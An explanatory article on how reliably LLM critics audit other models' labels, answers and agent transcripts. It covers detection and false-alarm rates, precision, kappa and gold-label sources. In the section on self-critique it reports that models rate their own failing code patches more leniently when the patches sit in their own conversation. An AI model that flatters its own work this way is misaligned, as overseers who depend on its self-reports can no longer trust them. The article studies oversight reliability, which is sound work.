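# The Reliability of LLM Critics That Audit Other Models' Outputs

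## What an LLM critic does

An LLM critic is a large language model (LLM) that checks work done by a language model. That work may be a label on a document, a grade on an essay, an answer to a question, or the log of an agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools with little supervision). The critic judges whether the work is right and usually gives reasons. It can be a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt or a model trained for the job, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT.

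People hand over the checking mostly because they cannot keep up. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, starts from the observation that models now turn out code, documents and analyses faster than anyone can review them. Labelling has the same trouble. Researchers gave labelling to models because human labellers are slow and expensive, and having people re-read every label would bring the whole cost back. Agent logs are worse still. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 agent transcripts to get through in one 2026 investigation, often millions of tokens long, and used AI to read them, as Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, recount. (A token is the unit in which a model reads text, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one.)

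The use of LLM critics has spread well beyond research. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a study by the research firm GWI, in which 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Some of them now use one AI system to check the facts in another's output. Software makers also build this kind of check into their products. On 30 March, Microsoft (2026) published plans for Critique, a step in its Copilot assistant's report-writing agent, Researcher, in which Anthropic's Claude reviews a report drafted by OpenAI's GPT before it is delivered.

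### One email out of a thousand

Suppose a company has a model, called the annotator, label 1,000 customer emails as "complaint" or "not a complaint". It gets 100 wrong, and nobody knows which 100. A second model, called the critic, then audits all 1,000 labels.

In one of the 100 mislabelled emails, a customer thanks the company for last month's quick refund, mentions that the lid of the replacement kettle will not close either, and asks how to send it back. The annotator labels the email "not a complaint" and adds a short rationale saying that the writer is friendly and is asking about returns.

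The critic's prompt contains the email, the label, the rationale and the company's definition of a complaint, which covers any email that reports a problem with a product or service, whatever its tone. The critic must write a sentence or two of reasoning and then a verdict of "true" or "false" on whether the label is correct, in a fixed format that a program can read. The definition is a form of guidance, the term for anything the critic receives to help it judge the item. Guidance can also be a list of common error types, worked examples or a reference answer.

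Here the critic returns "false" and explains that the rationale relies on tone, while the email reports a faulty lid. The company's software changes the label to "complaint", which reduces the number of wrong labels from 100 to 99. If the critic had returned "true", the error would have stayed. If it had instead returned "false" on one of the 900 correct labels, the software would have made that label wrong, raising the number of errors to 101. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the critic has many more chances to introduce an error than to fix one.

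Counting any of this requires a gold label for each email, the label that everyone agrees to treat as correct. It can come from people who settle their disagreements, a known answer, or an error the experimenter planted. Gold labels have faults too. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and counted any other defect a reviewer found as a false alarm, even if the defect was real.

The closest real counterpart to the email audit is in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026). The study used 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source software projects, debated whether new projects had passed their probation. GPT-4o classified whether each email used any of six kinds of argument, such as an assessment of how well a project's mentors had done. A second GPT-4o call then received the definition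 of the argument, the email, the first call's rationale and a description of two common errors, and returned a true-or-false verdict. Two experts produced the gold labels by coding 120 emails independently and discussing their differences. The team later tightened its rules and corrected some of these labels, after errors in the full collection showed that the definitions had been unclear.

Their critic reviewed only the positive labels, about 15% of the total. This saves money and suits a task where positives are rare and often wrong, but it would miss the kettle email, which was wrongly labeled negative.

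### Critics, judges and judges of judges

Researchers call a model that scores or ranks outputs an "LLM-as-a-judge." A judge might read a question and an answer and return a score of 7 out of 10. A critic reviews an existing score or label and determines whether it should stand.

Reviewing a judge's score is usually called meta-judging. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this work and describes a meta-judge as a "judge of judges". The meta-judge receives the question, the answer and the judge's evaluation, then confirms, corrects or criticises the evaluation. In one system the survey covers, several models score each judgment, and the system discards any judgment that scores below a threshold. In another, the meta-judge picks the better of two judgments of the same answer, and the developers train the judge on those choices.

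Papers do not use these names consistently. A model that checks a mathematical solution may be called a critic, a verifier or a judge, and the tasks are nearly the same when the only question is whether the answer is right. The difference matters more when the first verdict comes with a rationale. A critic then reads an argument for one conclusion before it has worked out its own, which may help it find the weak point or may lead it to the same mistake. Dunivin and colleagues saw this risk even for the human auditor, who read the rationales but had to decide each case from the email alone. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several prompts for critics of image and text labels. A critic that reasoned step by step from the item and its label did best on four of six datasets, where the prompts it beat included one that told the critic to attack the annotator's reasoning.

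Silva and colleagues see limited value in stacking models on top of each other, because the models tend to share biases and a meta-judge mostly tests whether a judgment is consistent rather than whether it is true. In the kettle rationale, a friendly tone and a question about returns fit the label "not a complaint", and the mistake only becomes clear when the rationale is compared with the email and the definition.

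### Flagging, overturning and writing a critique

A critic can do three separate jobs. It can flag an output as suspect so that someone reviews it. It can replace the output with another. Or it can write a critique that a human or a model uses to improve the output. A critic that is good at one of these jobs may not be good at the others.

In the email audit, flagging a label also overturns it, because there are only two labels and rejecting one selects the other. When there are more possible answers, flagging and overturning are separate steps. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of the 1,047 test items in MedCalc-Bench, a collection of medical calculations. In the first phase, an LLM auditor with web access compared each official answer with the record of how it was produced and flagged the suspect ones. Recalculating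 the answers was a separate, later phase. This separation makes sense because an auditor can be right to reject an answer and still replace it with a wrong one, for example by changing a 4 to a 5 when the true answer is 6. Lin and colleagues leave the second step to people. Their critic estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, and human reviewers correct the most suspicious ones.

The effect of a critic's mistake also depends on the job it is given. Dunivin and colleagues checked 60 positive labels for each kind of argument, and the counts here are calculated from their published rates. For assessments of mentors, 32 of the 60 labels were invalid. The critic rejected 27 of them, along with 7 valid ones. If the critic had only flagged labels for review, a person would have read 34 emails and restored the 7 valid labels. In their pipeline, rejection overturned the label, so those 7 were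 lost. For arguments about compliance with Apache policy, the critic rejected no valid labels but caught only 7 of the 12 invalid ones. Its rejections there were safe to act on, but anyone relying on it to find the invalid labels would have missed five.

A critic can make an accurate critique and still reach the wrong verdict. An email may contain several grounds for the same label. Dunivin and colleagues found that their critic would correctly reject one ground and then throw out the whole label, even though another ground was enough to support it. They added a rule that the label stands if any ground survives, and repeated it in capitals as critically important, but the critic still sometimes broke it.

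Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepCritic* that existing critics of mathematical work write shallow comments that mostly repeat the solution, which leads to wrong verdicts and gives the reviser little to use. One of their examples asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even numbers. The solution under review calls the first number x and the sum y², and asserts that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be multiples of 4. A small general-purpose model restated this step and accepted it. The critic that Yang and colleagues trained marked the step as an error, as they had themselves, and explained that y need only be even.

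That reason is false. If y is 4, then x is 1 and the numbers are 1, 3, 5 and 7, which are odd. Because x has to be even, y − 2 and y + 2 are multiples of 4 in every valid case. The smallest valid case is y = 6, where 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36. The solution did skip part of the proof, so marking the step down is defensible, and a test that scored only the verdict would have given this critic full marks. But a reviser who followed the critique could end up answering 16 instead of 36.

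Some products find and repair faults in the same step. Microsoft's help page, for example, describes Critique as both checking and improving the draft.

### Self-critique and the fresh session

A model can check its own output (self-critique) or a different model's (cross-critique). The Apache study used self-critique, with GPT-4o in both roles. The Self-Refine loop also uses self-critique, and the model then rewrites its output. Microsoft's pairing of GPT and Claude is cross-critique. Lin and colleagues compared the two approaches by testing six models, including GPT-4o, as critics of GPT-4o's labels. The best critic was usually a model other than GPT-4o, though GPT-4o was close on most datasets.

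In self-critique, a model can check its work either in a fresh session, where the work arrives like any other document, or in the conversation that produced it, where the model's earlier turns are still part of its input. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of staying in the same conversation. Models wrote patches for bugs in real software and rated them for correctness. In a fresh session, they rated a patch that passed its tests above one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated its patch in the same response that contained it, and to 92% when it did so in the next turn, mainly because bad patches got higher ratings. Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to produce this leniency; the code had to be in the model's own part of the conversation.

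*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a related gap in mathematics, where models often fail to correct an error in their own work that they do correct in someone else's. The models made some of these missing corrections when forced to continue with a word such as "But" or "However", so they already had the ability to make them.

The case for a fresh session is weaker when the work under review is longer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier preprint by Song, reported that a fresh session beat the original one. When Song later excluded a run whose records may not have been raw model output, most of the advantage disappeared. On F1, a score that is high only if a reviewer finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms, the fresh session got 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The comparison was also uneven, since only the reviewer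 in the original session had seen the request behind the work. However, a second review in the original session got 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session.

The two sets of results may be compatible. The errors in Song's study were added in separate sessions, so the reviewer in the original conversation had not made them there. Khullar and colleagues found the leniency strongest towards what a model had just produced, and weak or absent towards the work of other models and people. If a critic will run at the end of the annotator's own conversation, testing it on a fixed set of other people's examples can therefore make it look more reliable than it will be in use.

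## How a critic's reliability is measured

Every verdict in the email audit falls into one of four cells, because the label is either wrong or correct and the critic either flags it or passes it. Suppose the company's critic flags 80% of the wrong labels and 15% of the correct ones. With 100 wrong labels among the 1,000, the counts are:

| | Critic flags | Critic passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
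| Label wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Label correct | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

The label error rate, e, is the share of labels that were wrong before the audit (here 100 out of 1,000, or 0.10). The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong labels that the critic flags (80 out of 100, or 0.80). The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct labels that it flags (135 out of 900, or 0.15).

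Since d and f each come from a single row, neither changes merely because errors become rarer. Precision, the share of flags that are right, draws on both rows:

precision = ed / (ed + (1 − e)f)

Here the critic finds four-fifths of the errors, but only 80 of its 215 flags (37%) are correct, and the rest are false alarms.

Balanced accuracy averages the critic's success on the two rows:

balanced accuracy = (d + (1 − f)) / 2

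Balanced accuracy in the email example is 82.5%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for choosing a judge to compare models, because a judge's errors shrink the differences it reports. If a share x of a model's outputs is bad, the judge flags dx + f(1 − x) of them, where d is the share of bad outputs it flags and f is the share of good outputs it flags. The reported difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by d − f, which is 0.65 in the email example. If one annotator gets 10% of labels wrong and another gets 20% wrong, the judge flags 21.5% and 28% of their labels, a gap of 6.5 points instead of 10. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + d − f)/2, so ranking judges by it is the same as ranking them by d − f.

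Estimating d reliably takes many gold labels. If experts check 100 emails at random, only about 10 will have wrong labels. If a critic flags 8 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%.

### When "positive" means "accepted"

Researchers who study critics of mathematical or factual answers often count acceptance as the positive case, which swaps the names of these rates. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the true positive rate as the probability that a verifier accepts a correct answer. A reader who mistook this for the detection rate would think the email critic's detection rate was 85% instead of 80%, and the mistake would be far larger for a critic that approves nearly everything. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same convention, so its false positives are wrong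 answers that the verifier accepted.

| Name when acceptance is positive | What it measures | Conversion | Email critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Correct labels accepted | 1 − f | 85% |
| False negative rate | Correct labels rejected | f | 15% |
| True negative rate | Wrong labels rejected | d | 80% |
| False positive rate | Wrong labels accepted | 1 − d | 20% |
| Precision | Accepted labels that are correct | (1 − e)(1 − f) / ((1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)) | 97% |

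Precision changes most between the two conventions, from 37% to 97% for the same critic on the same emails. (Subtracting the annotator's 90% accuracy from the 97% gives about 7 points, which Lu and colleagues call verifier gain.) F1 rises from 0.51 to 0.91. Balanced accuracy and kappa don't change.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the critic's verdict matches the gold label. The email critic correctly rejects 80 wrong labels and approves 765 correct ones, so it agrees with people 84.5% of the time, but a critic that approved every label would agree 90% of the time.

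For *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) built a set of questions about Indian financial regulation, including 62 that ask whether two passages contradict each other. The correct answer is "No" for 53 of the 62, so a model that always answered "No" would score 85.5%. Two of the twelve models tested scored lower than that.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

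kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the critic placed the same number of flags at random. The email critic flags 21.5% of the labels, and 10% of the labels are wrong, so pₑ = 0.215 × 0.10 + 0.785 × 0.90 = 0.728. Kappa is (0.845 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.43. For the critic that approves everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.90, so kappa is 0.

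Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common errors are. The next table keeps the critic fixed at d = 0.80 and f = 0.15 and changes only the annotator's error rate.

| Label error rate | Precision | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 82.5% | 0.65 | 82.5% |
| 10% | 37% | 84.5% | 0.43 | 82.5% |
| 2% | 10% | 84.9% | 0.14 | 82.5% |

A developer who tests a critic on a set that is half errors, and then runs it on work that is 98% correct, should expect kappa to fall sharply even if the critic performs exactly as before. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because most items in its validation sets belong to one category, and reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. These measures make sense for comparing careful human annotators, but they would again rank the critic that approves everything above the one that finds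 errors, with scores of 0.80 against 0.69 on PABAK and 0.89 against 0.79 on AC1.

Published kappas can also differ from raw agreement for reasons other than the correction for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges with expert preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. If the two answers won equally often, correcting 85% agreement for chance would give a kappa of 0.70. The published kappas are probably lower than that because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

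### When overturning flagged labels helps

Once the software has reversed every flagged label, two groups of errors are left: the wrong labels that the critic passed, and the correct labels that it flagged. As a share of all labels,

errors after the audit = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The audit helps only if this is smaller than e. Taking e from both sides leaves (1 − e)f < ed, and solving for e gives

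e > f / (f + d)

For the email critic, the threshold is 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16%. The annotator's error rate is only 10%, so the audit increases the number of errors from 100 to 155. It leaves 20 old errors and adds 135 new ones. If the annotator had got 200 labels wrong, the same critic would have cut the errors to 160.

The condition is equivalent to precision above 50%, which is hard to achieve when the annotator makes few errors. At a 10% error rate, a critic that catches 80% of errors must keep its false-alarm rate below 8.9%. Even a critic that catches every error must keep it below 11.1%.

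With two possible labels, accuracy after the audit equals the critic's raw agreement with the gold labels, which is 84.5% here. Raw agreement is therefore the right figure for deciding whether to use the audit, provided it is compared with the annotator's own accuracy of 90%. The audit would lower accuracy, and one can't tell this from the critic's kappa of 0.43 or its balanced accuracy of 82.5%.

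Which critic looks better can depend on the measure. Collot and colleagues describe two judges looking for violations in 1,000 items, 83 of which contain one. The first judge catches more violations and has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. Now suppose two critics with the same detection and false-alarm rates as these judges checked 1,000 labels, 83 of them wrong, and overturned every label they flagged. The first critic would leave 153 errors and the second 105, so the second would do less harm, though both would leave more errors than the original 83.

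*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a 2026 audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, shows that a reasonable-looking filter can flag far more correct answers than wrong ones. A program flagged an official answer whenever at least half of the models agreed on a different one. An automated verifier then ruled on 998 of the flags. It found the models' answer right in 238 cases and the official answer right in 653, with the rest uncertain or wrong on both sides. Switching every flagged answer to the models' answer would therefore have spoiled far more answers than it repaired.

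When there are more than two possible labels and the critic picks the right replacement for a share r of the wrong labels it flags, the threshold becomes f / (f + dr). With the email critic's rates and r = 0.5, the annotator would have to be wrong more than 27% of the time for overturning the flagged labels to improve accuracy.

All this assumes that someone knows e, which in practice means having people check a random sample of the labels.

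### Where gold labels come from

Each of these numbers is only as reliable as the gold labels used to compute it. Those labels come from planted errors, known answers or human adjudication, and each source misses something different.

Experimenters can make up for a shortage of wrong labels by planting errors. They can plant as many as the test needs, and they know where each one is. OpenAI tested CriticGPT with inserted bugs in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic caught many more of the bugs than human contractors did.

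Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a model write 1,164 contradictions into AI research papers. People who reviewed 50 of them judged that 34% did not fit with the neighbouring sentences, so a critic could notice the poor fit without understanding the contradiction. How hard the errors are to find also depends on which model plants them. In *FLAWS* (2025), another test built on scientific papers, errors inserted by GPT-5 were generally harder to identify than those inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on artificial errors and on 147 real ones taken from published corrections. The model did substantially worse on the real ones, which the paper attributes to the background knowledge and complicated edits that real corrections involve.

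In tests that use planted errors, a critic's report of a real defect that nobody planted may count as a false alarm, as happened in Song's experiment. These tests may also need a second model to judge whether a critique has found the planted error. Teo and colleagues used such a model, and for one review system it recognised 86.8% of the successful detections. At that rate, a critic that finds 80% of the errors would appear to find 69%.

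Some researchers compromise by provoking real errors. They might withhold the passage a model needs to answer a question and collect the answers it makes up. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of methods for detecting made-up content, calls such data "semi-natural". The model produces these errors itself, but the data over-represents whatever kind of failure the set-up provokes.

Problems with known answers avoid that artificiality because the annotator makes its own mistakes, and an answer key identifies them. But keys contain errors, and so do the programs that compare answers with them. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent mistakes to a faulty question, key or grader, and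 the other four to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. A critic that accepted this answer would be right, but the test would count it as having missed an error.

Correcting the benchmarks raised scores sharply. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Some of that rise could come from how the team chose which questions to check. On this benchmark, the physicists checked only questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol in an earlier run, and dropped the faulty ones. A faulty question would have stayed in if any of the model's answers had happened to match the answer key.

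*From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical exam keys that partly avoids this bias. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 612 questions. Sixty were drawn at random from those that every model solved, and the rest were questions on which leading models disagreed or all twelve models failed. The audit hid each question's group from Claude and required it to choose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, also a model, was told to defend the key but upheld 125 of the 136 flags. This figure does not establish how many flags a physician would uphold.

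Human adjudication can handle cases that have no answer key, such as whether an email counts as a complaint. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) reports that many apparent LLM mistakes turned out, on adjudication, to be errors in earlier human labels. The study used 640 examples from four datasets, each asking whether a text was factually consistent with its source. Four LLMs labelled the examples, each with four different prompts, and the team averaged the results into one combined label per example. Two of the researchers then judged every example where this label differed from the original, without seeing either label.

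One study found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% when measured against the corrected labels. One smaller model, fine-tuned on data with the original kind of labels, fell from second place to eighth out of nine.

When the models and the original labels conflicted, the models were still wrong slightly more often. The published percentages work out at 182 conflicts, of which the experts decided 84 in the models' favour, a precision of 46%. Overturning every disputed label would have raised the number of errors from 84 to 98. When the models' combined confidence was above 95%, however, more than two-thirds of their objections were right, so an audit limited to those cases would have improved the labels.

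The experts did not check the 458 examples on which the models agreed with the original label. If both were wrong, the error stayed in the gold labels, so the true error rates could be higher and the models' corrected scores are probably somewhat too high. Nahum and colleagues report that agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.49 before they discussed their differences and 0.85 afterwards.

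When experts remain divided, a critic's measured reliability depends on whose opinion is treated as correct. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites an LLM judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

### Why agreement between two models is not enough

Agreement between two models can be measured without human labels, but both models can agree and be wrong. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), which measures whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, collected enough data to test whether agreement is evidence that both are right. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 independently classified 20,548 responses as refusal or compliance, and they agreed 96.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.942.

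Three people then judged a separate sample of about 1,000 responses. Kappa against their majority verdict was 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Claude. These good results support the judges' validity, whereas the 0.942 shows only that the judges would mostly give the same verdict, right or wrong.

The difference was much larger on "covert" prompts, which put the improper request in ordinary research language. The judges agreed with each other on 92.4% of the responses to these prompts, but with the people on only about 77%. Each verdict has two options, so if the human sample was typical, both judges must have disagreed with the people on roughly 19% of covert responses. Comparing the two judges could not have revealed those cases, because they gave the same verdict. Some of the cases may not be mistakes by the judges, since the three people were unanimous on only 77% of the covert responses.

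The overall kappa is also misleadingly high, since it exceeds the kappa for any of the five kinds of prompt. This is probably because harmless prompts have their own pair of labels, which the judges could never confuse with the labels for improper requests, and pooling the prompts counts this as agreement.

Pall found the same problem on the financial questions. Two judges from different model families agreed on 79.9% of 874 answers. Pall reviewed 64 of the answers they agreed on and rejected the shared verdict in 7. On 174 disputed cases, Pall sided with one judge 56.9% of the time and with the other 43.1%, so the disagreements did not establish which judge was more reliable.

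Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence of reliability, because a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself every time. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave almost the same verdicts each time but strongly favoured answers based on their position in the prompt.

### A verdict read backwards

A critic's measured reliability also depends on the program that reads its verdicts. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied whether small models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first graded run produced 190 CORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and no INCORRECT or UNCLEAR verdicts, and it put the initial accuracy of a model with only 1.5 billion parameters at 100% on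 trivia questions.

Aamir and Bin Adil used a program that searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT" first. Because "INCORRECT" contains that word, the program counted every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT" and reported no incorrect answers. They knew this was impossible because they had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer. They fixed the program to match whole words and to test for "INCORRECT" first. They advise looking at the distribution of verdicts before trusting any of them, and being suspicious of a zero count for an outcome known to occur or an accuracy too high for the model.

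The same bug in the email audit would make the critic approve everything. Its agreement with people would rise from 84.5% to 90%, which could easily be mistaken for an improvement. The bug would be visible in the number of flags, which would drop from 215 to zero.

When the program cannot read a verdict, Lu and colleagues discard it, while Zhou and colleagues count it as half an acceptance. In SciIntBench, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to return a usable verdict on 4.5% of responses overall and on 7% of responses to the most covert prompts. If such failures are more common on difficult items, discarding them makes a critic look more reliable than it is.

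## Does a stronger model make a better critic?

People setting up an audit like the email one usually choose the strongest model available as the critic. Zhou and colleagues trace this practice to the assumption that the better a model is at solving a problem, the better it will be at checking someone else's solution. Several earlier studies support that assumption. For example, Krumdick and colleagues found that a judge's performance varies considerably with whether it can answer the question itself.

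The counterargument is that checking an answer can take far less ability than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may be infeasible, but multiplying two proposed factors shows whether they give the number. For some optimisation problems, a second set of numbers called a dual certificate proves that no better solution exists, and checking that proof takes much less work than finding the solution. If a critic's work were always like this, a small model could check a large one.

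This holds for tasks where a wrong answer fails some test that doesn't require redoing the work, such as writing code that has a thorough test suite or solving a sudoku. The argument applies much less to the emails. To check the label "not a complaint", the critic has to read the email and apply the company's definition, just as the annotator did. And with only two labels, judging one amounts to choosing between them. Any advantage the critic has must come from elsewhere, such as better guidance.

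Mathematical solutions fall in between. A reader can check them line by line, and one serious error is enough to reject the whole solution. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) builds on this by splitting the critic's work between a component that lists possible errors and another that checks whether each is real and serious. But Zhou and colleagues found that LLM critics often solve the problem again and compare answers. Checking a solution this way is about as hard as producing one.

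*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a similar limit outside mathematics. The study divided queries into those where a large model could improve a response by itself and those where it needed a user's feedback. The same model then compared two responses by a smaller model, one written with the feedback and one without. Its accuracy was 15.5 percentage points lower on the queries where it had needed feedback.

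### Fifteen models check one another

Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both annotators and critics to find out what makes checking succeed. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. "7B" means 7 billion.) The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions in logic and graduate-level science.

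Each of the 15 models attempted every problem 64 times, and their average success rate measured how easy the problem was. The critics then read eight answers per problem from each annotator, half of them wrong where possible. They had no reference answer and wrote an explanation before giving a verdict.

Critics rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty. These false alarms seem to happen because critics that solve a hard problem themselves often get it wrong, then reject a correct answer that doesn't match their own.

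In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob can pick match the colour of the ball Alice moved. GPT-4o rejected this answer. It treated the bags as matching only if Bob returned the same ball Alice had moved, and it gave the probability as 1/5, although even that mistaken reading gives 1/6. On the hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution.

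A critic that solves the question itself and compares answers can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the critic always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct answer, and if the annotator's errors are evenly spread, it will approve the half of the wrong answers that match its own. Its balanced accuracy would be 25%. Zhou and colleagues explain critics' scores below 50% on the hardest logic questions this way.

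Critics caught far fewer errors in answers written by stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Critics accepted most correct answers from every answering model, and slightly more from the strong ones. The detection rates covered only problems that every answering model had got wrong at least once, so the difference did not arise simply because the strong models failed on harder problems.

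Weak annotators made easily visible errors, such as bad arithmetic, contradictions or a missing final answer. When asked for the chance that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the chance was 100%. Stronger annotators were more likely to miss a case early on and reason consistently from there, which gives a critic fewer visible signs of the error.

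Faulty answer keys, like those the physicists found in benchmarks, could explain some of the drop in detection, because a larger share of the answers marked wrong may be correct when the annotator is strong.

### When GPT-4o added little

Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over all problems, the models that solved more were also better critics, as is usually assumed. The pattern changed when they separated the problems by difficulty.

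| Average success rate on the problems | How balanced accuracy changed with the critic's own ability |
|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | Levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and stayed flat in the other subjects |
| 40–50% (medium) | Rose steadily |
| 80–90% (easy) | Rose steadily until critics could solve about 90% of the problems, then much faster |

Models that solve problems about equally well can differ as critics. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both gave the right answer nearly every time, yet their balanced accuracy as critics differed by about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this gap reflects how well each model detects subtle errors in reasoning it did not produce.

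The study also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B by verifier gain, the amount by which accuracy rises when only the answers the critic accepts are kept. GPT-4o's lead was smaller on the easiest and hardest problems, and it shrank as the annotator got stronger. On the logic and science questions, both critics caught fewer than half of the strongest annotator's errors, and the 7B model caught more of them than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o kept a slight lead in balanced accuracy there only because it accepted more of the correct answers.

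This is a weak argument for buying the smaller critic, because the two performed alike mainly where neither helped much, with gains of about 10 points or less. Easy problems had few errors to remove, and on the hardest ones neither critic could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. On problems that were hard but not the hardest, GPT-4o was clearly better. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing both critics on a sample with known answers and paying for the larger one if its balanced accuracy is much higher.

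A strong model can also use fewer tokens as a critic than as an annotator, with similar accuracy. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 95.2% when it answered them itself, using 482 tokens per prompt. When it instead filtered answers from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, accuracy was 95.4% and GPT-4o used 193 tokens per prompt. However, Qwen3-4B scored 93.8% without a critic, so there were few errors to catch. The benefit was larger for Gemma2-9B, which trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and by 2.5 points afterwards.

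### What happens when the annotator is upgraded

A detection rate depends on both the critic and the annotator, so the company can't assume that its critic will still catch 80% of wrong labels if the annotator changes. Suppose a stronger annotator gets 50 labels wrong instead of 100, but the critic catches only 40% of them. That drop from 80% to 40% is smaller than the drop from 68% to 17% in mathematics.

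| | Old annotator | New annotator, as the company expects | New annotator, with harder errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong labels flagged | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong labels missed | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 135 | 143 | 143 |
| Precision | 37% | 22% | 12% |

If staff review every flag and correct the real errors, 20 wrong labels remain with the old annotator and 30 with the new one, even though the new one made half as many mistakes. The false-alarm rate is 15% in all three columns, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it might fall a little with a stronger annotator. That would improve precision without reducing the number of missed errors. Detection might also fall less for labels than for mathematics, since a two-line rationale gives a strong annotator less room to build a convincing argument.

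Other studies confirm that a critic's measured accuracy depends on which model's work it checks. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on choosing between a sound answer and one in which GPT-4o had planted errors. When a second model wrote the errors, the judges' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed much the same on several kinds of test. This suggests the company could often keep the same critic after an upgrade, but would have to measure its error rates again.

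*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) asked judges to flag answers that had adopted an error the experimenters introduced. A Gemini judge had a precision of 89.2% on GPT's answers and 78.1% on Grok's. Across all the judges, most apparent false alarms were on answers that refused or pointed out a conflict in the information, so precision can depend on an annotator's habits as well as its ability.

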